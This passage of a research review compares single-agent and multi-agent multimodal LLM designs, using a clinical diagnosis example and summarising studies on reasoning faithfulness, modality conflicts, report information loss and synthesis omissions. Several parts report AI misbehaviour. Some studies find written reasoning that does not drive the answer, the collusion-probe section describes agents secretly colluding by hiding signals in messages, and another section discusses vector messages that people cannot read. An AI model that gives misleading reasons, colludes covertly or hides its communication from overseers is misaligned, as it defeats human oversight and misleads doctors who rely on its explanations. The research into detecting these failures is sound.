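*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) reports that answers depended even less on the written reasoning. Khanzadeh inverted the logic of a GPT-4o agent's first reasoning step, let the agent continue, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge how similar the new answer was to the original. The answers stayed essentially the same for 92% of general-knowledge questions and 96% of science questions, but only 20% of mathematics questions. For example, when the altered first step denied that humans cause climate change, the agent still gave nearly its original answer about global warming.

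These percentages call for caution because the setup describes 500 questions, while the results cover only 30 audited traces. The agent also often noticed the contradiction in its next steps and returned to its original view. Khanzadeh counts this as unfaithful "reasoning theater", but if the agent writes "that premise is wrong" and then answers correctly, the visible reasoning may explain the answer quite well. The experiment does show that an agent seldom needs its written steps for facts it already knows. In mathematics, it has to work with the intermediate results.

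A diagnosis usually falls between recalling a known fact and doing a calculation, and a report can influence it without settling it. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found such partial influence in poker. Its agents kept explicit profiles of their opponents, and the researchers changed a single trait, such as an opponent's aggressiveness, while keeping everything else the same. The agent's action changed in 26–27% of cases, and 88–89% of the shifts went in the expected direction. That is reasonable, since the trait is only one of many considerations in a poker decision. Likewise, an orchestrator shouldn't change its diagnosis over every detail in a report.

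### Two links to test

In a specialist system, we can test whether each report depends on its modality and whether the synthesis depends on the reports. If replacing the chest images with blank ones doesn't change the diagnosis, the trace shows why. Either the image report also stayed the same, so the specialist did not depend on its images, or the report changed but the change did not affect the orchestrator's synthesis. A single agent has no independent image report to compare, so the same test shows only that the images had no effect on the diagnosis.

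The second link, from the written reasoning to the answer, depends on what the orchestrator can read. If it can read only the reports, and contexts are properly isolated, information from the images can reach the answer only through the image report. An orchestrator with access to the raw images can bypass that report, just as a single agent can bypass what it wrote about the images. The models in *Breaking the Chain* also had access to the original input, so the paper's results apply most directly to single agents and to orchestrators with raw inputs.

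An orchestrator without the raw inputs can still answer from prior knowledge. An engineer can measure the effect of that knowledge by giving the orchestrator the question with all the reports blank. If the question mentions a breathless patient with a fever, the orchestrator may well answer "pneumonia", which will often be correct. A correct diagnosis in such a case doesn't show that the orchestrator used the reports. Drug injury is a less obvious guess, so unusual cases test the second link better than common ones.

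Even if the orchestrator depends on the reports, its synthesis can also give inaccurate reasons for the answer, so an engineer should test each stated reason separately, for example by changing the blood report to "clear signs of infection". Specialists therefore give the engineer more places to test for unfaithful reasoning text, but they don't prevent it.

### Do models use the images they describe?

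A good score on an image benchmark is weak evidence that an image specialist uses its images. Asadi and colleagues built a model that took first place on a standard benchmark of chest X-ray questions without access to any X-rays. It needed only the wording of the questions and general medical knowledge. A specialist with a high score could therefore write reports that don't depend on the images. Its engineers can test this by swapping in another patient's images and checking whether the report changes.

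Some newer models zoom in on parts of an image while they reason and include the enlarged crops in the trace, but these crops may not be better evidence of what determined the answer. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. They replaced the crops with wrong regions of the same image and, separately, inserted mistakes into the written steps. Wrong crops barely changed accuracy, while mistakes in the text changed it much more.

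Liu and colleagues blame the training, which rewarded the models for including crops whether or not the crops showed anything useful. They propose rewarding a crop only if another model can answer the question from it alone. The experiment doesn't show that the models ignored the image entirely, because the full image stayed in context. Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers, since newly wrong answers cancel out newly correct ones. Still, a doctor who sees an enlarged patch of lung in the trace can't assume that it led to the diagnosis.

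*Attention*, the weight a model gives to each piece of its input while it processes the rest, is not a reliable substitute for these tests. *When Language Overrules* (2025) sorted questions by how strongly the attention of the model LLaVA-1.5-7B favoured text over images, and then removed the images. This had the largest effect on the questions where the model had given the images the least attention relative to text, so anyone judging by attention alone would have thought those images hardly mattered.

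### Which input wins a conflict

When two inputs disagree, the answer shows which one the model followed. In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave four open models images paired with contradictory text. With either source alone, the models answered more than 80% of questions correctly. When the image and text conflicted, three of the models followed the text in 55–57% of cases and the image in 30–33%. The fourth, Qwen3-VL-8B, followed the image in 47% of cases and the text in 42%.

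Blurring the images sharply reduced their influence on the answers. At the strongest blur, Qwen3-VL-8B still answered 65% of questions correctly from the image alone, but it followed the image only 3% of the time when the image and text conflicted. Favoring the more reliable source can be reasonable, but it becomes a problem if the model's explanation still cites the image. With a slightly blurred chest scan, for example, the model could base its answer almost entirely on the accompanying note yet still describe the lungs in detail.

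Asking for an explanation can also change which evidence a model follows. On one of the conflict benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-8B followed the image in 93% of cases when it answered directly but in 38% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate rose from 7% to 79%. So written reasoning, or at least the request for it, can greatly affect the answer. An engineer who tests a system only on direct answers can't assume that it uses the same evidence when it writes explanations.

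Researchers have often described multimodal models as biased towards text. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) confirms this for models that take audio. When a recording and a text contradicted each other, representative models strongly favoured the text. The researchers tested both orders of recording and text to rule out position as the cause.

Results for images are less consistent. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, tested 13 models with passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training. They presented each passage either as ordinary text or as an image of that text. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, followed the passage more often when it was an image. When a text and an image supported different answers, reversing their order changed the preferred format for eight of the 13 models on one dataset and six on the other. Many open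 models favoured whichever source came second.

Lee and colleagues used pictures of written passages, so their results may not apply to scans and photographs. The results still suggest a simple check for a single-agent system, which is to run the case twice, once with the images before the note and once with them after it. If the diagnosis changes, then something other than the medical evidence determined it, and the effect of the order will not appear in the written reasons.

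In a multi-agent system, the orchestrator receives text from every specialist, so a preference for images or text can no longer decide between them. The orchestrator may still favour the report that comes last or sounds most confident, but the system is more transparent because both positions are on record. If the image specialist reports "clear lungs" and the note describes severe lung disease, a reader can find the disagreement and ask how the orchestrator resolved it. A single agent may resolve it inside the network and write a fluent explanation of only the side it chose.

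### Looking inside the models

An engineer with access to a model's activations can sometimes find where it resolves a conflict between an image and text. Pan and colleagues looked at *attention heads*, the components that move information between parts of the input. They ran the model with the image alone, with the text alone, and with the two in conflict. They copied one head's output from the image-only run into the conflict run and measured whether the image's answer became more likely. They did the same with the text-only run and the text's answer. A head scored highly if it made the expected answer more likely both times.

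About 30 of more than 1,000 attention heads had most of the influence, and ten examples were enough to find them. Strengthening these heads' attention to the image raised the share of conflicts in which Qwen3-VL-8B followed the image from 47% to 80%. Shifting their attention towards the text raised the share in which it followed the text from 42% to 87%. Adjusting 30 random heads had almost no effect, so the selected heads do help determine which input the model follows.

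This is a notable advance on 2025, when Agarwal wrote that such tools worked mainly on text models. He doubted that they would transfer to multimodal models, which process each input with different components and then mix the results. Pan and colleagues succeeded by studying the shared language model after the image had entered it. But their models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the two sources supported clearly different answers. The amiodarone diagnosis is harder to analyse because it depends on combining the image and the note rather than choosing between them.

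Internal inspection of multi-agent systems is at an earlier stage, and the main experiments concern secret collusion rather than medical evidence. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) used a *probe*, a small classifier that reads activations, to give each agent a suspicion score, then combined the scores for the group. The best methods separated colluding from honest groups almost perfectly, even in a blackjack game where the agents hid their signals in ordinary messages.

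Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found a flaw in this kind of test. All the colluding agents had been instructed to collude and none of the honest agents had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When they added agents that received the same instruction and refused it, the published type of probe could not tell the two apart. Their own best probe could distinguish them, scoring 1.00 where 0.5 is chance, but its score fell to 0.61 once they removed the instruction from the context. A probe trained on agents that had freely chosen whether to collude reached 0.73, so the activations contain some trace of the decision.

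An engineer could easily make the same mistake with an orchestrator. A probe meant to detect whether the image report influenced the diagnosis might detect only that the context contains the report. To rule this out, the engineer would need cases where the report is in the context but doesn't influence the diagnosis, and the editing test is a good way to find them.

Inspecting internals currently helps more with a single model. One network processes both the image and the note, so an engineer can compare runs and trace how the model chose between them. In a specialist system, the evidence passes through several networks connected by text, and an engineer can't tell from a probe on the orchestrator whether the image specialist used its images. However, that text is much easier to edit than activations, and editing it requires no access to the models' internals, which matters when the models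 come from different companies. In Agent-Omni, an outside engineer could inspect the activations of the open-weight models that handle text and audio, but not those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reads the images and makes the final decision.

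## What specialist reports leave out

An orchestrator that can read only the specialists' reports is easy to test, but even a perfect one can't recover what those reports omit. Information theory makes this limit exact. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context (here the images, blood tests and note) and M the messages that the specialists write. The specialists produce the messages from the context, so M = g(C), where g may include some randomness. *Mutual information*, written I(Y;C), measures how much a reader's uncertainty about Y falls on learning C. It is one bit if C settles a question with two equally likely answers, and zero if C is irrelevant. The *data processing inequality* is then

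I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M).

In words, processing the evidence cannot add information about the answer. The proof is short. A reader who already has C learns nothing more about Y from M, so C and M together carry exactly as much information as C alone. That total splits into what M carries and what C would still add for a reader who has finished M:

I(Y;C) = I(Y;M) + I(Y;C | M).

The last term is the loss. It can't be negative, and when it is zero, the reports are sufficient. For example, a report that omits the patient's postcode probably loses nothing that matters to the diagnosis.

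The inequality compares what an ideal reader could infer from C and from M, but real models are not ideal readers. An image specialist trained on a million scans may recognise a pattern that a general model misses in the same scan. The specialist's report can then be more useful to the orchestrator than the scan itself.

### The argument for one agent

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use the inequality to argue that a single agent should be the default. Their argument has four steps:

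1. The agents in a multi-agent system write their messages M from a context C that a single agent would have in full.
2. By the data processing inequality, at least as much uncertainty about Y remains after reading M as after reading C. In symbols, H(Y | M) ≥ H(Y | C), where H is the remaining uncertainty.
3. Anyone with C can imitate the best possible decision rule for M, by first generating the messages from C and then applying the rule to them.
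4. So the lowest error rate achievable from C is no higher than the lowest achievable from M.

The argument assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly, however long or cluttered it is. Tran and Kiela also require equal thinking budgets, meaning the same number of tokens (pieces of text) for intermediate reasoning in both designs. The budget doesn't affect the four steps, which concern the best possible rule, however much computation it needs. Equal budgets matter in experiments because a multi-agent system makes more calls and can look better simply by using more reasoning tokens.

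The bound also holds only if the agents use no outside information. If the note specialist looks up amiodarone in a drug database, its report contains information that was not in C. *PACE* (2026) lists external tools among the ways multi-agent systems can escape the bound, along with tasks that require separate contexts.

Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets in which the model has to chain several facts together. They compared a single agent with five multi-agent variants:

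- *Sequential*: a planner splits the question into steps, and workers solve them in order.
- *Subtask-parallel*: workers solve separate parts of the question at the same time.
- *Parallel roles*: two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic each receive the whole question.
- *Debate*: two agents answer and then criticise each other.
- *Ensemble*: several agents answer, and a judge picks one answer.

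In the first four, a further agent combines the results. Average accuracy over all four models and both question sets was:

| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Subtask-parallel | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

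At 100 tokens, the smallest budget, four of the five variants beat the single agent, but Tran and Kiela point out that the models produce hardly any useful reasoning at that budget in either design. From 500 tokens upwards the single agent had the best average, though not for every individual model. On MuSiQue, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro did 3 to 5 points better in a debate than as a standard single agent at each of these budgets.

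By 10,000 tokens, the three variants that give every worker the whole question had almost caught up, while the two that divide it were still about three to four points behind. This fits the idea that dividing the question loses information, although the variants differ in other ways too.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about specialists for images and notes. Tran and Kiela used only text, and they divided the work of answering a question, whereas image and note specialists each receive only part of the evidence. An image specialist can't make up for a bad plan by checking the note, because it never received it.

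### Two correct reports and no answer

Dividing the evidence among specialists can make the answer impossible to recover even when none of them makes a mistake. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which connector arrived. Each connector is equally likely to be type A or type B, independently of the other. The question is whether the two match.

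| Ordered | Delivered | First agent's probability of a match | Second agent's probability of a match | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| A | B | 50% | 50% | No |
| B | A | 50% | 50% | No |
| B | B | 50% | 50% | Yes |

Both agents are right to report 50% every time. The orchestrator therefore receives the same two numbers in all four cases and can only guess. If the agents had sent "A" and "B" instead, the answer would have been obvious. This is an extreme case of joint evidence, because neither fact alone changes the probability of a match.

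Chu and Shen define the *reporting loss* as

Δ_P = R\*(P\*) − R\*(U) = I(Y;U | S, P\*).

U is all the agents' private evidence, S is whatever they share, and P\* is the list of exact probabilities each agent would report. R\* is the lowest average penalty a forecaster could achieve, where the penalty for giving probability p to the outcome that occurs is −log p. With only the two reports, the best forecast is 50%, and the penalty is log 2, or one bit. With the connector types, the penalty is zero. The reporting loss is therefore one bit, which is all the information in the answer. This loss is the same kind of quantity as the loss term in the data processing inequality, with probability reports as the messages.

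The experiment used a harder version, in which orders and products also had a capacity and a temperature rating. When the agents sent probabilities, which a fixed formula combined, the system got 44 of 60 test cases right. When a program forwarded the specifications and a language model read them, the system got all 60 right. Two of the three models had reported the correct probabilities, so for them the format alone caused the errors. A score of 44 is poor, because 46 of the 64 possible combinations are incompatible and a system that always answered "incompatible" would have done about as well.

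In a separate task with two noisy sensors and a two-part code, Chu and Shen varied the reporting loss across nine settings. For the larger Qwen model, the extra penalty from using probabilities stayed within 0.020 nats of the calculated loss (a bit is about 0.69 nats). So the calculated loss can predict how much worse a system will do, at least in synthetic tasks where every probability is known.

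Probabilities are enough when each agent's evidence bears on the answer independently. Suppose a machine has a 50% chance of being faulty, and three sensors are each right 70% of the time. If two indicate a fault and one doesn't, the agents report 70%, 70% and 30%. Multiplying the odds gives 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3, or 70%, the same probability someone with all three readings would reach. If the agents also share some evidence, the formula has to count that evidence only once. With that correction, both Qwen models matched the exact answer in all 32 patterns of readings.

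A hospital could combine separate probabilities of pneumonia from an X-ray and a blood test fairly safely if the two results are roughly independent among patients with the same diagnosis, but not if the meaning of one finding depends on the other.

### The missing drug name

Specialists that write prose can lose joint evidence in the same way. Consider two patients whose files differ only in one line of the note:

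| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Drug in the note | Amiodarone | Bisoprolol |
| Image report | Patchy shadows in both lungs | Patchy shadows in both lungs |
| Blood report | No clear sign of infection | No clear sign of infection |
| Note report | Irregular heartbeat, on treatment | Irregular heartbeat, on treatment |
| Best diagnosis from the full file | Drug injury | Another cause |

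Although every report is accurate, the orchestrator can't tell the two kinds of patient apart. If the hospital saw both kinds equally often and the drug name settled the diagnosis, the reports would lose one bit of information, as in the connector example. A single agent given the whole file would have the drug name in its input.

The note specialist's mistake is easier to fix than the connector problem, because a written report can list the drugs. But the specialist has no information about the shadows, so it can't easily tell that the drugs belong in the report. It would have been reasonable to leave bisoprolol, a common heart drug, out of a short summary.

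One remedy is to let the orchestrator ask the specialist for what it needs. Chu and Shen tested this with a maintenance manual. One agent held the manual, which had 16 or 64 entries, and another knew which error code mattered. When the first agent had to send entries without knowing the code, within a limit of 64 tokens, the system got 74 of 100 cases right. When the second agent sent the code first, the system got all 100 right. Sending the code first no longer helped when a compact encoding let the whole manual fit, so a complete report can work as well as asking. The remedy also depends on the agent asking. A smaller model, Gemma, left the code out of its message in 32 of 50 exchanges.

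In the hospital, the orchestrator could send the note specialist the question "Does the patient take any drug that can injure the lungs?" A pointed question like this weakens the isolation between specialists, but that hardly matters for a drug list, since anyone can check whether the drug's name is in the note. Giving specialists more information about what the others need can make their reports more complete, but it also makes the specialists less independent.

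Without such questions, agents are bad at working out which facts only they know. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 tasks in which a group has to pool its facts. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate a town, and the facts they all share favour a wrong choice. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together these facts rule out the bridge. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck, so the tunnel is ruled out too.

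Across 15 models, groups of agents reached the right answer 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The agents in groups mostly repeated what everyone already knew, but they could use a private fact once one of them mentioned it. Human groups in a smaller trial had the same trouble, with 38.5% correct after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start.

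These figures probably overstate the problem for specialist systems. The researchers kept only the generated tasks that agents nearly always failed without pooling their information, and they didn't tell the agents that their information differed. An orchestrator's context includes the fact that each specialist has a different input, and the orchestrator can require a full list of findings. More structured communication improved the groups' results considerably.

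### Images and voices in words

A note specialist can avoid most of this loss by copying out the relevant lines, but an image specialist can't do the same because there is no complete list of what an image contains.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CaptionQA*, measured how much of an image's information a written description preserves. They had models describe 657 images and gave the descriptions to a text-only model, which answered 33,027 multiple-choice questions about the images. GPT-5 answered close to 98% correctly when it saw the images, and accuracy fell by roughly 9 points when the text-only model worked from GPT-5's descriptions. The drop was 9.2 to 16.4 points for the strong proprietary models and up to 32.4 for open ones.

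The loss depended on the kind of image. GPT-5's descriptions lost about 5 points on shopping pages and 7 on documents, where much of the content is already text. They lost 11 on everyday photographs and 14 on scenes for robots, where positions and actions matter more. A chest scan seems closer to the photographs and robot scenes, though the benchmark contains no medical images.

Lengthening descriptions from an average of 21 words to 317 raised scores by 33.8 points, but lengthening them further to 471 words added only 0.35. Listing the topics a description should cover lowered scores by 10.8 points on average, because the models tended to fill in the list like a form. A specialist report with fixed fields could have the same problem.

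Two features of the experiment may make the loss look larger than it would be in practice. The model that read the descriptions, Qwen2.5-72B, was often weaker than the one that had answered from the image, and the models wrote their descriptions without knowing the questions. But the second condition is realistic for joint evidence, because the image specialist doesn't know which details of the image the note will make important.

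A model that scores well with images may still write poor reports. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the small model LLaVA-OneVision-7B were about one point apart when they answered from the images, and 17 points apart when another model had to rely on their descriptions. An engineer should therefore test an image specialist on its reports.

The missing details can be small. *Read Before You Use* (2026) took 245 stored records that contained enough information to answer a question and replaced their images with captions. With captions from GPT-4o-mini, 60.8% of the records were still fully sufficient to answer the question, and with captions from Qwen3-VL-4B, 67.3% were. In one case, the captions described a whiteboard with dates on it but didn't mention that some of the dates were crossed out.

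For many problems, though, a good description is enough. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), a text-only model answered over 75% of visual reasoning questions correctly from captions by larger vision models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Be My Eyes*, let a text-only model question a small vision model for up to five turns. The comparison is useful because the text-only model was GPT-4o with its access to images removed, so the same model could also take the test with the images:

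| Test | No images | Conversation with vision model | Images directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU Pro, college subjects | 29.4% | 49.9% | 56.7% |
| MMMU Pro, medical questions | 32.2% | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| MathVista, diagrams and charts | 30.9% | 68.3% | 65.6% |

On the first two tests, conversation recovered about three-quarters and two-thirds of the benefit of having the images. On MathVista it did better than direct access. Some of that success comes from the small vision model, which had extra training for the task and wrote the final answer with the image still available. Limiting the conversation to a single turn lowered scores by only one or two points on these general tests, so follow-up questions added little. Mokaria and colleagues find that agent systems that combine modalities inside the model generally outperform those that first turn everything into language.

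Transcribing speech loses a different kind of evidence. For *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, Mangla (2026) created 183 phone calls in which the words stay the same but the sound changes what an agent should do. In one, a customer agrees to have the electricity disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background. The standard transcript that Mangla tested omitted 35 of 36 second voices and 11 of 13 background sounds. Transcripts also lose tone of voice. When *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) removed the part of a speech model's input that carries tone, accuracy on emotion, gender, age and accent fell from 64.8% to 38.1%, while accuracy on questions about content hardly changed.

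But a single model with the full recording often fails to use it. All four leading systems in Mangla's test recognised the beeping monitor when asked about it, but three still scheduled the disconnection. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar result for two speech models, which used little of the acoustic information available inside them.

Text can even work better than audio if it includes the right details. A text-only model scored 0.76 when given a written description of how the caller sounded, while no system that worked from the audio without help scored above 0.57. Mangla wrote the descriptions from the instructions used to generate the voices, so a real audio specialist would probably do worse. Still, the result suggests that an audio specialist should report details like "caller breathless, monitor beeping" alongside the words, because even an accurate transcript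 can leave out important information.

### When the context is too long

The case for a single agent is weakest when its context C is so long or crowded that the model misses evidence in it. A specialist with a short context might find that evidence, and its report can then give the orchestrator more information about the answer than the single model would have extracted from C. This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, which assumes an ideal reader that uses all the information in C.

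Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, found a large effect of this kind. They gave four models batches of 5 to 80 clinical tasks, such as finding a research abstract, extracting a field from a discharge note or calculating a dose. Either a single agent handled the whole batch, or an orchestrator sent each task to its own worker. At five tasks, the multi-agent design was 90.6% accurate and the single agent 73.1%. At 80 tasks, the multi-agent design fell to 65.3% and the single agent to 16.6%.

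With GPT-4.1-mini, the best of the four models, both designs started at 96%. At 80 tasks the workers still reached 91.4%, while the single agent had fallen to 33.9% and was using 3.9 million tokens instead of 60,000. Some single-agent runs with the other models returned no valid answer, which makes the averages harder to interpret.

The tasks were independent, since finding an abstract doesn't require the result of a dose calculation, so the orchestrator only had to collect the answers. The study therefore shows the benefit of separate contexts but not the problems that arise when evidence in one context changes the meaning of evidence in another. A single patient's case, with a few images, a blood table and a page of notes, is also much closer to the small batches than to the large ones.

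Tran and Kiela looked for the same effect by damaging the text given to Qwen3-30B. The sequential multi-agent system overtook the single agent when they masked 70% of the text or replaced 70% of it with random words, but the single agent stayed ahead when they deleted text or added irrelevant sentences, even at the highest level of damage. Length and clutter alone may therefore not justify using specialists.

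*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) describes the choice between one agent and several as a trade-off between two drawbacks. A single agent incurs an "attention tax" because each step adds text to its context and makes later steps less reliable. A multi-agent system incurs a "handoff tax" whenever one agent summarises its work for the next. Dividing the task becomes worthwhile once the attention tax exceeds the handoff tax.

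They measured both drawbacks on a task in which a model reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time, and predicted that agents handling five transactions each would outperform a single agent on ledgers longer than about ten transactions. The multi-agent system did do better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction. They didn't test shorter ledgers, so the crossover at about ten transactions remains a prediction.

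Stronger models change the balance. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, model the gain from passing a shorter message as

gain = H(C | M) − β × (I(Y;C) − I(Y;M)),

where Y is now what the next agent has to work out. (The formula here leaves out that agent's own instructions.) The first term is the amount of context that the message removes, and the second is the useful information lost, weighted by β. They expect β to be larger for more capable models, which cope better with clutter and so have less to gain from a summary. In 18 comparisons, separate contexts helped when the messages kept nearly everything useful, especially for weaker models. The gain shrank or reversed when messages lost information, especially for stronger ones. β is an interpretation of these results rather than something they measured directly, so the formula explains the pattern better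 than it predicts a new case.

An engineer can check which drawback matters in a particular system by giving the single agent the whole hospital file, and then only the relevant pages. If it connects amiodarone to the shadows only when given the relevant pages, the longer context is the problem, and a specialist that searches the notes could help. If it makes the connection both times, adding specialists can only lose information.

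### Sending vectors instead of reports

Another way to reduce the loss is for agents to communicate without words. A model works internally with *vectors* (long lists of numbers) and turns them into text one token at a time. In *latent communication*, one agent passes its vectors directly to the next.

The possible gain in capacity is large. According to *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a token can carry about 15 bits, while a typical vector inside a model has room for more than 40,000. This is storage capacity, and many of those bits may have nothing to do with the patient. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) includes a theorem on how much text is needed to express such vectors without loss. Under an assumption about how models represent concepts, each vector requires a number of tokens at least proportional to d/log V, where d is the length of the vector and V is the vocabulary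 size. For a vector of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, this ratio is 256 (using base-2 logarithms), but the theorem does not specify the constant that multiplies it.

*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tested whether the receiving agent uses what it receives. The sender read four invented facts, and the receiver had to answer a multiple-choice question about them with four options, using only the sender's stored vectors. In the main test, the receiver was right 100% of the time. When the sender had read irrelevant facts instead, the receiver scored 23–25%, about the same as guessing.

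On ordinary test questions, which the receiver could attempt alone, the content of the vectors made little or no detectable difference. On medical exam questions, replacing the vectors with zeros reduced accuracy by 14.7 points, but using vectors from a different question reduced it by only 0.4. The receiver apparently needed normal-looking input in that position, almost regardless of its content. An engineer who saw only the 14.7-point drop might wrongly conclude that the agents were exchanging useful findings.

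Vectors could, in principle, convey details that the image specialist can't put into words, such as the texture of a shadow. But a doctor can't read them, and an engineer can't correct "clear lungs" to "patchy shadows" in a list of 4,096 numbers. Liu suggests keeping language for final answers and for tasks that people oversee, and using vectors for signals between agents. In a specialist system, however, the messages between agents are the reports that are supposed to make the system transparent.

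A system could send the orchestrator both a written report and the vectors. The doctor could then read the report, but the orchestrator could still base its diagnosis on the vectors alone, just as an orchestrator with the raw images can reach a diagnosis without using the image report.

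## What the final synthesis drops

Suppose the note specialist reports "amiodarone for one year", and the synthesis then reads: "Patchy shadows in both lungs, most likely pneumonia. Start antibiotics and repeat the scan." This is a failure of *retention*, because the orchestrator received the name of the drug but left it out. If the note specialist had written only "irregular heartbeat, on treatment", the orchestrator would never have received the drug's name, and the same synthesis would have come from a failure of sufficiency.

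Suppose the reports contain five details relevant to the decision: the shadows, their possible causes, the lack of clear signs of infection, the irregular heartbeat and the year of amiodarone treatment. Retention is 80% whether the synthesis leaves out only the drug or only the heartbeat. The percentage is useful for comparing systems over many cases, but it's a poor guide to whether a particular synthesis is safe.

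### Selection and omission

A synthesis has to be shorter than the reports it combines, so it must omit some details. If the shadows are unmistakable, the orchestrator can justifiably skip the image specialist's remark about slight blurring. An omission is harmful if the missing detail would have changed a competent reader's decision or made them less sure.

*Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital choosing a supplier of scanners. One supplier has a spotless electrical safety record, but customers who needed urgent repairs waited nine days for a response. A summary that includes the safety record but omits the repair delays can change the hospital's decision. A program that checks each sentence against the reports would still pass the summary, because every sentence in it is supported.

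Omissions are harder to notice in fluent writing than on a form, where an empty box shows that something is missing. A well-written paragraph about pneumonia can leave out amiodarone and still seem complete.

### Following a marked detail

Measuring such losses requires knowing in advance which detail should survive. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 tasks in software engineering, software operations and data engineering. In 232 of them, the researchers gave the first agent a requirement with a unique label, such as DATASOURCE_CRM_API_V5, and searched every later agent's output for that exact string. The score for a run is the deepest layer of agents that the label reached, divided by the number of layers.

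The tasks used five arrangements of agents. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a converging graph, several agents send their outputs to one agent, which merges them. Specialists report to an orchestrator in the same way.

| Model | Average score, all arrangements | Chain | Converging | Converging tasks where the merging agent dropped the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 94.0% | 97.4% | 81.7% | 6 of 45 |
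| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 84.5% | 83.9% | 64.4% | 8 of 45 |
| GPT 4.1 mini | 80.3% | 75.9% | 49.4% | 11 of 45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6% | 48.3% | 20.7% | 22 of 45 |

The arrangement of agents explained between 7% (for Qwen) and 40% (for Llama) of the variance in these scores. Those figures somewhat overstate the importance of good merging because they include a fully connected arrangement, where agents could send the label directly without another agent forwarding it, and every model scored 100%. The comparison between chains and converging graphs is more relevant to specialist systems, and the difference was in the same direction for all four models.

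The label failed to reach the last layer in 90 of the 180 converging runs. In 47 of these, the merging agent received the label in at least one input but left it out of its output. In another 21, the merging agent kept the label but a later agent dropped it. In the remaining 22, the merging agent never received the label, so these were failures of sufficiency. In all but one of those, the first agent had never passed the label on.

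In one of the 47 cases, two agents sent their work to a third, which wrote the configuration file for deploying some software. One had stated, under the heading "Critical Security Constraint", that all software images must come from an approved private registry. The other agent's output didn't mention this. The finished file looked complete, specifying the number of copies, the update strategy and the resource limits, but it left out the registry rule despite the explicit warning.

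Mazumder and colleagues attribute such cases to a bottleneck in synthesis, where an agent weighing competing inputs discards information that appears in only one of them. The traces fit this explanation, but the researchers designed a different task for each arrangement, so the chains and the converging graphs also differed in the work they involved. A stronger test would put the same requirement in one branch, then in two, and compare the results.

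The benchmark has other limits. Exact matching can count a requirement as lost when the agent has paraphrased it. The researchers checked the 47 cases and found none of the label's words in the merged output, but this doesn't rule out a paraphrase. None of the tasks involve medicine or images. All four models are small or inexpensive, which matters because the best lost far less than the worst.

### Choosing what to keep

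An orchestrator that can't keep everything needs a rule for what to keep. Imel and colleagues tested two rules that seem natural and found that each fails in predictable cases. The first keeps the facts that only one agent reported, since no other agent will supply them. The second keeps the facts that bear on the decision.

The researchers wrote 60 decisions, each with three options, four agents and twelve true facts. Five facts support the best option, three favour a rival and four are irrelevant. They then varied which kinds of fact all four agents held and which only one held, giving 480 tasks built from the same sentences. A script made every agent state everything it knew, so no evidence was lost before a program cut the list to about 60% of its full length. A model then chose an option using the facts that remained.

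For Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

| Facts passed on | Average over all tasks | Useful facts rare, misleading facts shared |
|---|---|---|
| Rarest first | 64.0% | 96.7% |
| Most relevant first | 72.6% | about 75% |
| All twelve | 73.1% | 54.4% |

On average, keeping the rarest facts was no better than picking at random, which scored 64.5%. The rarity rule did very well when the useful facts were rare, but accuracy fell to between 18% and 40% when the useful facts were shared and the misleading ones were rare. Even a perfect relevance rule lets misleading facts through, because a fact that favours the wrong option is still relevant.

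The balance of the remaining facts predicted accuracy. When those facts favoured the wrong option by two, the model chose correctly 13.5% of the time, and when they favoured the right option by four or more, it did so 96.2% of the time. Keeping most of the facts therefore does not guarantee a good decision. In the last column of the table, the rarest-first rule kept nine of the twelve facts on average, and the model did far better with those nine than with all twelve.

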